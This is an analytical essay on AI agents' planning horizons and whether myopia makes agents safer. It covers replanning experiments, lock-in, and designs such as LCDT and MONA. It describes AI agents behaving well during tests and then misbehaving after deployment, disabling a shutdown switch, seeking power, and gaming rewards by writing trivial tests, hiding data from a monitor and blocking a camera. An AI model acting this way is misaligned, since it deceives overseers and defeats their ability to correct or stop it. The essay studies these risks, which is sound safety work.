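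Bounded foresight has no role here because the questions have no later consequences to examine. Looking further ahead would not help a model recall the capital of France, for example. The pressure in the prompt is new input but not good evidence. A model that changes its answer may be deferring to the user or responding to the multiple-choice format.

Yang also asked 11 models whether scheming was the best course of action, and all of them rejected it. Some of the same models had schemed in earlier tests, which Yang treats as evidence of akrasia. But disapproving of scheming in general is different from planning how to act in a particular test. A model could disapprove of scheming and still fail to recognise its own behaviour as scheming.

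Contradicting an earlier judgement isn't always a fault. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) describes an agent in which one process keeps or discards conclusions and another assesses whether it should keep them. If the first process has better information, forcing it to follow the assessment makes the agent's decisions worse. The essay presents this as a possibility that depends on how reliable each process is assumed to be. It suggests that consistency tests should also check whether the agent should have followed its earlier judgement.

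### Early mistakes that stay

In the experiments so far, researchers looked for departures from a plan and then had to guess at the cause. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* instead varies how far ahead the same model looks and measures what goes wrong.

In its main tasks, an agent answers a question by moving through a network of facts. To find the river that runs through a composer's birthplace, for example, the agent would follow one link from the composer to the town and another from the town to the river. Every network contains a route to the answer. The study also identifies traps, which are first steps that score well on their own but lead away from the answer or make the route much longer.

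The researchers compared four strategies. One takes whichever next step scores best. Beam search also scores next steps but keeps the eight best partial routes. A third looks two steps ahead. FLARE, their proposed method, simulates routes three steps ahead, takes one step and plans again.

| Strategy | Fell into a trap at the first step | Average step of first error | Reached the answer after an error |
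|---|---|---|---|
| Best next step | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Two steps ahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

Agents rarely recovered from early greedy choices. An agent that considered only the next step recovered from about one error in 18, and even FLARE recovered from only three in ten. The strategies performed equally well after being forced to take a correct first step, and all of them failed after being forced into a trap.

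This is good evidence that short look-ahead causes early mistakes, because the researchers controlled the look-ahead. It is weaker evidence about what language models do by default, because the greedy agent was designed to be greedy. FLARE also uses more computation per step and scores whole routes instead of single steps, so look-ahead depth alone does not account for its advantage.

The experiment does not measure reversals. The greedy agent has no intentions about later steps that it could reverse, and the researchers did not record what the deeper planners intended. An agent that reaches the answer after an error has found a way back, but it may have done so without changing its plan.

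The paper's loss bound shows how lock-in can repeat throughout a long task. Suppose a task lasts T steps, an agent looks H steps ahead and ignores everything later, and no single step pays more than R. Then there are tasks in which the agent falls short of the best possible total by at least

R × ⌊(T − 1)/(H + 1)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. In a task of 13 steps, an agent with a depth of 2 can lose 4R and one with a depth of 5 can lose 2R.

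To prove this, the paper divides the task into stretches of H + 1 steps. At the start of each stretch, the agent chooses between a left and a right path. Neither path gives any reward for H steps, and then only the right path gives a reward, R. When the agent chooses, it sees no reward on either path. It breaks ties by going left, so it goes left every time and collects nothing.

The bound describes a worst case that depends largely on how the agent breaks ties. An agent that tossed a coin at each fork would lose only half as much on average. But a designer could remove the ties by adding a tiny reward for going left, and the agent would then lose almost as much as in the original worst case.

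After the agent's first step to the left, its window moves forward to cover the last step of the stretch. The agent would now see the payment on the right if it could still get there, but the left path has no way across, so the window has moved too late to affect the choice.

Adding a single crossing between the paths turns this lock-in into a reversal. Suppose the depth is 2, and after one step to the left the agent can either continue or cross to the right path. At the start, it sees two steps without rewards and plans to continue left. One step later, it sees that crossing leads to R, so it changes its plan, crosses and collects the reward. Its foresight and the timing of the rewards are the same as before.

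Crossing may also carry a penalty, in which case the agent will cross only if the newly visible reward exceeds it. In the reversal condition, this penalty adds to the lead that a new step has to overcome. So agents with the same planning depth will reverse if the penalty is small but stay locked in if it is large.

An agent that can undo a bad move may still never do so. Suppose an agent with a depth of 3, meaning it looks three steps ahead, is at a fork with a prize four steps along the right-hand branch. If it takes one step left, the prize is five steps away, including the step back. Each further step left adds to the distance, so the agent never finds a reason to turn back, even though it could undo every move.

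An agent may rarely reverse its commitments because it looks far enough ahead to choose correctly from the start, or because its mistakes cannot be undone. A low rate of reversals therefore does not show that an agent looks far ahead.

The paper includes one comparison between keeping a whole plan and replanning. On 200 ALFWorld tasks with GPT-4o-mini, an agent that searched ahead and committed to the full sequence of actions succeeded on 73.5 per cent, while FLARE, which committed to one action at a time, succeeded on 77.8 per cent. The difference is about nine tasks, which chance could easily produce, and FLARE also differs in other ways. When FLARE failed on the fact networks, it often looped or stopped too early. Repeated reversals would produce loops, but so would poor exploration, which is the paper's explanation.

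### When to drop a failing strategy

Two years earlier, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, proposed a rule for when an agent should abandon its current approach. They picture a plan as a stack, with broad goals at the top and immediate tasks at the bottom. For example, an agent might want to solve an equation, plan to factor it, and be looking for two suitable numbers. The rule applies if replanning from any level, with everything the agent now knows, would give it a different immediate task. If the agent would now choose the quadratic formula, it should stop looking for the numbers.

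On this account, an agent wastes effort if it steps back too early and works out the same plan again, or if it steps back too late from a doomed approach. Lucassen and colleagues expected more capable models to come closer to the rule. This worried them because a model that reconsidered every level might also reconsider the goals that kept it safe.

The rule treats the agent's latest plan as the standard, so it doesn't account for anything that plan overlooks. The firm with a depth of 2 would be following the rule exactly if it abandoned its delivery for the bonus, but it would still end up worse off.

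The researchers tested the rule on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 with quadratic equations. The models had to start by factoring and switch to the quadratic formula if necessary. The researchers cut each written solution short at regular intervals and asked the model whether it should change its approach. A model that followed the rule would start to answer yes just before the point where it had switched. Yes answers rose in this way for GPT-4 but not for GPT-3.5-turbo.

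Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and the answers varied noticeably with the wording of the question. The equations were supposed to be impossible to factor, but both sample solutions in the paper involve equations that factor easily. In one, the model had already finished factoring when it switched to the formula, so the switch was unnecessary.

Later experiments show that agents often fail before they can compare strategies. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-sol sub-goals that it could not reach, and it handed control back to the planner in only 0.4 per cent of cases. Adding the relevant facts about the board raised the figure to 94.5 per cent, while adding irrelevant text of the same length left it at 0.4 per cent. The model readily dropped a blocked sub-goal once it was told about the obstacle, but it failed to identify the obstacle from the board itself. It therefore did not meet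 the 2024 rule's assumption that an agent replans with all available information.

Frequent reconsideration takes time, and it may also make agents less successful. Oota and colleagues compared agents that followed a fixed plan with agents that could revise the remaining steps after each observation. On ALFWorld, revising helped all three models, and Qwen's success rate rose from 55.0 to 66.2 per cent. On SWE-bench, however, Qwen's rate fell from 30.3 to 23.9 per cent and Gemma's from 24.7 to 17.0. The two kinds of agent differ in more than how often they reconsider, but the results do not support revising every plan as often as possible.

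### An experiment to isolate the moving horizon

A direct test needs a task in which only the agent's position changes between planning and acting. Suppose a prompt lists every link on a map, in shuffled order, with the points each link is worth. The agent has all the information from the start, but it must trace five links to find a reward five steps away. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis similarly used branching maps to measure how many steps models could plan without writing the steps down.

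All routes share a first step that gives no reward, then split into A and B. At step 2, A gives a reward of 6 and B gives 4. Every later step gives 1, except for one decisive step on B that gives 7. The researchers vary only the position of that decisive step. In a five-step task, the total reward is 9 for A and 13 for B, wherever the decisive step falls.

An agent with a depth of 3 and a terminal value of zero should behave as follows.

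| Step at which B pays 7 | Plan at the start | Choice after the first step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | B | B | Keeps a good plan |
| 4 | A | B | Reverses |
| 5 | A | A | Locked into the worse route |

Changing the position of one payment thus produces all three kinds of behaviour. Reversals should be most common when the payment falls one step beyond the agent's planning depth and become rarer as it moves earlier or later.

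The researchers can't set a language model's depth to 3, so they would have to measure its depth first. They could use separate maps to find how many links the model reliably follows when starting fresh, with the same limit on written reasoning as in the main test. The results would probably be somewhat blurred, because a model that sometimes looks three steps ahead and sometimes four would spread its reversals over two positions.

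Researchers would ask for the first two actions of the plan once the model has finished reasoning, because its preferences can change several times before then. After the first step, the model would receive the same list of links in a prompt of the same length, with only its position changed. Half of the runs would include its earlier plan in the prompt, and the other half would include irrelevant text of equal length. If the model reverses its choice only when the plan is missing, the written plan is keeping it committed, as resolute choice would.

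In the control, the model should replan after the same move and with the same depth, but the payment at the decisive step should be 7 on both routes. The newly visible payment then favours neither route, and A remains better throughout. Any switch from A to B in the control must come from noise, the change of prompt or some other effect of being asked again. The researchers should also have the model plan twice from the start, to measure how often its answer changes when it replans from the same position.

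Other explanations predict different patterns. Random slips should be equally common wherever the 7 falls. A growing context cannot explain a difference between prompts of the same length. Present bias would push the agent towards the immediate 6 on route A, whereas short foresight makes it switch from A to B.

A fairly small experiment could be enough. If 10 per cent of control runs and 25 per cent of main runs ended in a switch, about 100 independent maps in each condition would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

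To test lock-in, the researchers could run another version with the 7 at step 5 and a path from A to B at step 3 that deducts 3 points. An agent with a depth of 3 would still start along A, but at step 3 it would look far enough ahead to see the 7. It should then cross to B and finish with 12 points. Without the path, it would stay on A and finish with 9.

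## Whether short foresight makes an AI agent safer

The hope that a short-sighted AI agent would be safer depends on four claims:

1. A harmful long-range scheme costs the agent something now and pays off later.
2. An agent that cannot see the payoff will not start the scheme.
3. If the agent starts anyway, its later choices will override the scheme.
4. The agent's foresight is short and stays short.

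### The case for the argument

Deception fits the first claim well. In the button example from *Open Problems with Myopia*, the deceptive choice corresponds to leaving the button alone, where the agent gives up 1 point now to avoid losing 10 in the next episode. Xu and Hubinger therefore want agents that reliably press the button.

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* adds an overseer to a problem in which an agent passes through a series of tests before deployment. Misbehaving in a test earns 1 point and ends the run, while misbehaving after deployment earns 4. In the original problem the agent forgets how far it has got, but this example assumes that it remembers and that there are five tests. From the first test, the agent has to look six steps ahead to see the 4 points. If it looks only three steps ahead, it takes the 1 point immediately and the overseer catches it. If the same agent started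 at the fourth test, it would see the 4 points and behave well until deployment, so the tests work only if they start early enough before deployment.

The clearest example of the second claim is Koen Holtman's agent in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, which plans only N steps ahead and assigns no terminal value. Holtman thinks the short horizon makes oversight easier, keeps mistakes in the reward function about the far future from immediately affecting safety, and gives people a weakness to exploit if they ever have to fight the agent. The short-sighted planners in *Capability-Gated Planning* also behaved as the second claim predicts, since they never built a chain of tools too long for their window.

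Simple arithmetic gives the third claim some support. Some schemes succeed only if the agent completes every step. If such a scheme has 20 steps, and at each one the agent has an independent 10 per cent chance of switching to something more attractive, the agent will complete the scheme only about 12 per cent of the time.

The fourth claim is easiest to defend for an agent like Holtman's, because N is a number that the designer sets.

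### Harm that pays at once

An agent with short foresight can still take harmful actions that are rewarded immediately. For example, a chatbot may get a better rating for a reply that flatters the user. Farquhar and colleagues call this single-step reward hacking, getting a high reward for one undesired action. Xu and Hubinger give a more extreme example, in which an agent that wants immediate approval has an incentive to alter its overseer's brain chemistry.

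An agent with short foresight can also take all the steps of a long scheme if each step has an immediate benefit. For example, an agent that maintains a company's servers might ask for another permission whenever this would speed up its current job. After a year it may control the whole system, although it never planned to.

Short foresight can cause harm that a far-sighted agent with the same goals would avoid. An agent that manages a fishery and looks only one season ahead has no reason to leave any fish for the next. This harm gets worse as the horizon shortens, until the agent is too short-sighted to do much on a large scale. That point depends on what the agent can do within its horizon. A very capable agent might do great damage in hours, and even a limit of a few seconds might be too long. Limiting how many steps ahead the agent looks is even less reassuring, because a single command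 can delete an archive.

Short foresight also does not prevent honest misunderstandings. Xu and Hubinger imagine an agent that imitates people, sees someone buy paperclips and concludes that people want as many paperclips as possible. It could do enormous harm without deceiving anyone.

### Payoffs beyond the window

An agent can act on a payoff that its search does not reach. If it has learned that passing a test is worth 4 points, because deployment follows, it will pass up the 1 point even with a search depth of 1. Holtman's agent avoids this because it assigns zero value to anything beyond its window, but that also makes it worse at ordinary work. Designers who add good terminal values to improve its work also enable it to act on distant payoffs.

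Xu and Hubinger describe less obvious reasons for an agent to wait. Their agent is impatient rather than short-sighted, but these reasons could also apply to an agent with a short planning window, because the benefit of waiting comes within the current episode.

Suppose the agents in successive episodes reason alike. An agent that presses the button then has evidence that its predecessor pressed too, so it expects 1 − 10 = −9 points, compared with 0 if it doesn't press. Even if the agents don't reason exactly alike, not pressing looks better whenever the predecessor is more than 10 percentage points more likely to have pressed if the present agent presses than if it doesn't. An agent that counts only what its action causes would press anyway, since its predecessor has already acted.

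Uncertainty about time can have the same effect. If pressing takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000, an agent should not press if it thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that it is already past that step. A system that cannot tell a test from deployment is in a similar position.

An agent might also suspect that an earlier version of itself is simulating it to decide whether it should exist. The agent might then give up a point to benefit the earlier version, even though it could take a point for itself and stop.

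A later comment on *Open Problems with Myopia* argues that current reinforcement learning discourages most of this cooperation because it rewards agents for acting selfishly in these situations, though the comment still lists uncertainty about where the agent is as a concern. All these cases require fairly elaborate reasoning, so they are better evidence of gaps in the safety argument for short foresight than of how present systems behave.

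An agent could also look deceptive because of a short-sighted goal, such as simply wanting not to press the button. Xu and Hubinger point out that every sequence of actions fits some short-sighted goal, so knowing that an agent is short-sighted never guarantees that it is safe. They doubt that this matters much in practice, because a goal such as doing well in training seems more complicated than most training objectives.

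### When an agent intends to accept shutdown

The third claim helps only if later choices override harmful plans and leave good ones alone. But the same condition for a reversal applies whether the old plan is to keep control or to give it up, because it depends only on how that plan's lead compares with what the new step adds.

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for every step it works and nothing after people switch it off. Disabling the switch takes three steps, during which it earns nothing. The agent has a depth of 10 and a terminal value of zero, and it knows from the start that people will switch it off after eight steps. The table shows the points it can see for each plan as shutdown approaches.

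| Steps until shutdown | Accept shutdown | Disable the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 6 | 7 |

At first the agent plans to accept shutdown. Two steps later it starts to disable the switch, although it has learned nothing new from outside. If asked for its plan at the start, it could have answered truthfully and still given false confidence. An agent with a depth of 20 would plan to disable the switch from the beginning, so inspecting its plans might give some warning.

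With a depth of 6, the agent never disables the switch. Disabling it takes three steps, and by the time this looks better than working until shutdown, fewer than three steps remain. In this example, the greatest safe depth is twice the number of steps needed to disable the switch, so it would fall from 6 to 2 if the agent found a way to do it in one step.

The designer could instead give the agent a bonus for shutting down. At a depth of 10, any bonus above 4 points would keep it from disabling the switch, but at a depth of 20 the bonus would have to exceed 14. To choose the right amount, the designer therefore needs to know how far the agent looks ahead and how quickly it could disable the switch.

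In another of Holtman's designs, the agent plans as if the stop button had no effect, which removes its direct reason to protect itself from the button. But an agent that wants to make paperclips might still calculate that threatening people would work better if it first blocked their access to the button. A short horizon would help only if the benefit of the threat came after the horizon.

### Whether a new view favours control

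The shutdown example has only one plan on each side, but an agent that keeps control usually has more plans to choose from later, which can bias its reversals.

Suppose an agent has one possible next action after handing back control and nine after keeping it. Each action is worth a random amount between 0 and 1, which the agent sees only when its window moves. If its plan to hand back control leads by 0.3 points, it will change its mind 60 per cent of the time, compared with 0.3 per cent for a plan to keep control with the same lead. With one action on each side, both figures would be 24.5 per cent.

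The difference comes from comparing one action with the best of nine. A real agent's rewards are not random, and a designer could reward the agent well for handing back control. But without such a reward, the newly visible step is more likely to favour the side with more options.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses the same kind of comparison to ask whether agents with random desires would seek power. In his example, an agent is offered ten prizes, one a day, and must take one, which ends the game. The first day's prize is the best one time in ten, so a sophisticated agent waits on that day 90 per cent of the time. A resolute agent is also likely to wait, because nine of the ten possible plans begin with waiting.

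Short foresight greatly reduces this tendency. An agent with a depth of 2 compares today's prize only with tomorrow's, so it waits on the first day half the time. It waits past the third day only if each of the first four prizes is better than the one before, which happens in one game in 24. An agent that could see all ten prizes would wait past the third day in 70 per cent of games. This supports the safety argument, at least when keeping options open makes an agent dangerous.

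Gallow does not think that a preference for more choices amounts to a preference for survival or resources. For example, an agent might have to choose between stopping safely and playing Russian roulette, and face the same choice again each time it survives. Stopping ends the game, so most plans begin with playing. A resolute agent with random desires would therefore probably risk its life on the first turn.

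In the draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow also proves that random desires are as likely to favour one complete plan as another. A commenter objected that this doesn't show which first step is most likely. In the commenter's example, an agent can either make small changes to the world for a million steps or improve its technology first and then make larger changes. Each plan may be as likely as any other to win a direct comparison, yet nearly all the best plans could begin with the improvement. Gallow had already answered that two effects compete in a case like this. More plans may begin with the improvement, but they also leave more to chance, and it is hard to say which effect is stronger. The commenter replied that neither effect would matter if every result were certain and the number of available actions stayed the same.

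The commenter's example also shows when short foresight would prevent an agent from gathering power. In the example, improving technology takes one step and makes every later change ten times as large. An agent with a depth of 2 can either make two small changes or improve its technology and make one large change, so it already has good reason to improve its technology first. If the improvement took ten steps, the agent would need a depth of 12 before improving first would achieve more.

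*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a limited version of the claim that agents seek power. On this account, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes or probabilities of outcomes. If one branch of a decision tree offers everything a second branch does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first branch.

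But many branches cannot be ranked this way. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. On one branch, the agent can rule out any one of them and leave the other nine equally likely. On another, it can raise the chance of any one to 1 in 4 and leave each of the others at 1 in 12. An agent that objects to only one outcome should take the first branch, and an agent that wants only one should take the second. Tarsney concludes that the prediction is more useful for agents that could gain almost complete control, because such control would help achieve nearly any goal.

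Tarsney assumes that the agent is certain it will keep its goals and maximise the same thing at every later choice. An agent with a moving horizon doesn't fit this assumption, because it will later judge its options by the outcomes within a different window. Such an agent also overlooks options that open up beyond its present window, so a branch that offers much more power may look no better than another. Short foresight therefore weakens the case for expecting the agent to seek power deliberately, but it does little to stop the agent from using power it has acquired by accident.

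### Keeping the horizon short

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* notes that nobody knows how to estimate how short an agent's horizon should be. An agent may be too weak to compete with others if its horizon is too short and may deceive people if it is too long, and there may be no good value in between. A limit on the horizon blocks harmful plans and permits useful ones only if the harmful plans take more steps, but stealing a password may take fewer steps than installing a new server.

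Developers also have reason to raise the limit on foresight, since deeper look-ahead reduced early mistakes in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*. A company whose agents keep making such mistakes will probably want them to look further ahead, which costs less as computation gets cheaper.

A trained network has no setting for how far ahead it looks, so researchers have to influence this through training. The safety argument depends on myopic cognition, which myopic training does not guarantee.

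Short-term rewards could fail to produce myopic thinking in several ways. For example, a sales agent rewarded each evening for that day's sales may have learned from human writing to imitate people who plan for years. Training may also favour the goal of selling as much as possible over the goal of selling as much as possible by midnight, because a goal without a deadline is simpler.

Selection can also favour behaviour over longer periods than the reward covers. If a company trains 100 copies of an agent and each month replaces the worst half with copies of the best, it favours behaviour that does well over a month. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* cites work by Krueger and colleagues, who found that short-term rewards and zero weight on the future did not fully remove incentives for non-myopic behaviour. Such selection might produce only habits that happen to help the agent later, without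 the agent forecasting anything, but those habits could be just as harmful.

The reward may depend on a forecast. If a manager scores each day's work by guessing how it will affect the company next year, the agent can get a better score by learning to make the same guess. It might then choose its actions for their long-term effects, even though it gets its reward the same evening.

The most worrying route to concern for the future starts with an agent that has the wrong goal, such as selling only one product. If it cares only about today, it pursues that goal openly and gets a low reward. If it comes to care about the future, it has a reason to sell every product during training so that training doesn't change its goal. This raises its reward, so training may strengthen its concern for the future. Whether this happens depends partly on how easily training could correct the goal instead. These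 routes are mostly conjectures, but they explain why a short-term reward is weak evidence that a system thinks in the short term.

### Ignoring other agents

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes making an agent ignore its effects on other agents, however soon they would occur. LCDT stands for "lonely" causal decision theory. The agent starts with a diagram of what causes what. Before it decides, it removes the last link in every path from its action to another agent's decision or to its own later decisions. It replaces each of those decisions with a fixed guess, then picks the best action.

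In one test problem, an agent gets points for matching a person's choice in each of several rounds. An ordinary causal reasoner deliberately fails in every round before the last, because the person will then copy it in the last round, which earns more points overall. An LCDT agent doesn't believe that its failures can affect the person, so it matches the person's choice each time. In the problem where the agent cannot tell whether it is in a test or in deployment, an LCDT agent always misbehaves. The designers want this, because the overseer can then catch the misbehavior during training.

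Letting the agent consider even slightly more of its influence undoes this. The post considers a version that ignores its influence only after that influence has passed through one other decision. This version deliberately fails in the matching problem. It also changes its own decision procedure in most of the problems where it can, which the full LCDT agent has no incentive to do.

LCDT has serious drawbacks. An LCDT agent cannot usefully ask a person to open a door, because it doesn't believe that asking will make any difference. It also needs a correct list of which things are agents. If it models a person as a collection of mechanical parts, it will be as willing to deceive that person as any other agent would be. The post suggests using LCDT agents mainly to simulate other systems, which would not require them to influence anyone.

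LCDT also allows some long plans, because an agent that treats its later decisions as fixed can still prepare for them. For example, the firm with the job to prepare would do so if it were confident that it would deliver. An agent might carry out a harmful project in the same way if the project involved only machines.

### Approval in place of outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues try to keep the benefits of long-range planning without training the agent on long-range results. Their method, MONA, trains the agent on each step separately. The reward for a step includes an overseer's estimate of how useful that step will be later. The overseer can be a person, a panel or another AI system, but must not base the estimate on what happened after the agent acted.

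The overseer's approval works like a terminal value supplied from outside the agent. If the overseer recognised that expanding the job would lead to a penalty of 10, the firm would learn to deliver even if it looked only one step ahead. If the overseer saw only the bonus, the firm would learn to expand. The agent's useful foresight depends on the overseer's, regardless of what the agent could have worked out alone.

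Farquhar and colleagues proved that an agent trained this way has no incentive to influence later states or rewards, while one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to influence all of them. They then compared the two methods on three tasks where the agent could cheat by combining several steps.

| Task | What ordinary training taught the agent |
|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then the program | Write tests so simple that almost any program passes |
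| Summarise a loan application, then accept or reject it | Hide the applicant's nationality in the summary to get past a monitor |
| Move a block on a grid while a camera watches | Block the camera and score twice |

Agents trained with MONA avoided the cheating in all three tasks. In the programming task, they earned less of the measured reward than agents trained the ordinary way but did much better on a separate set of high-quality tests. This result held on average over ten runs of each method.

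The first two tasks used models based on Gemini 1.5 Flash and lasted only two steps. The grid task was longer but much simpler. The researchers built all three to contain a particular way of cheating, so the results are good evidence that removing the incentive to cheat can work, but weaker evidence about long, open-ended tasks. Noisy approval could still train a good agent, and more accurate approval trained a better one. But when approval depended on observed outcomes, those outcomes brought later payoffs back into the agent's reward. Cheating over several steps could then return, even though the agent still learned from one step at a time.

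Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes an incentive without guaranteeing how the agent will behave. A model might cheat because of a character it acquired elsewhere in training. It also has a reason to mislead the overseer about its current step.

MONA can also prevent an agent from learning excellent strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who judged the move in advance would probably have discouraged it. In early 2025 Farquhar and colleagues thought existing systems posed too little risk to justify this loss, and recommended studying MONA for future systems with strongly superhuman abilities.
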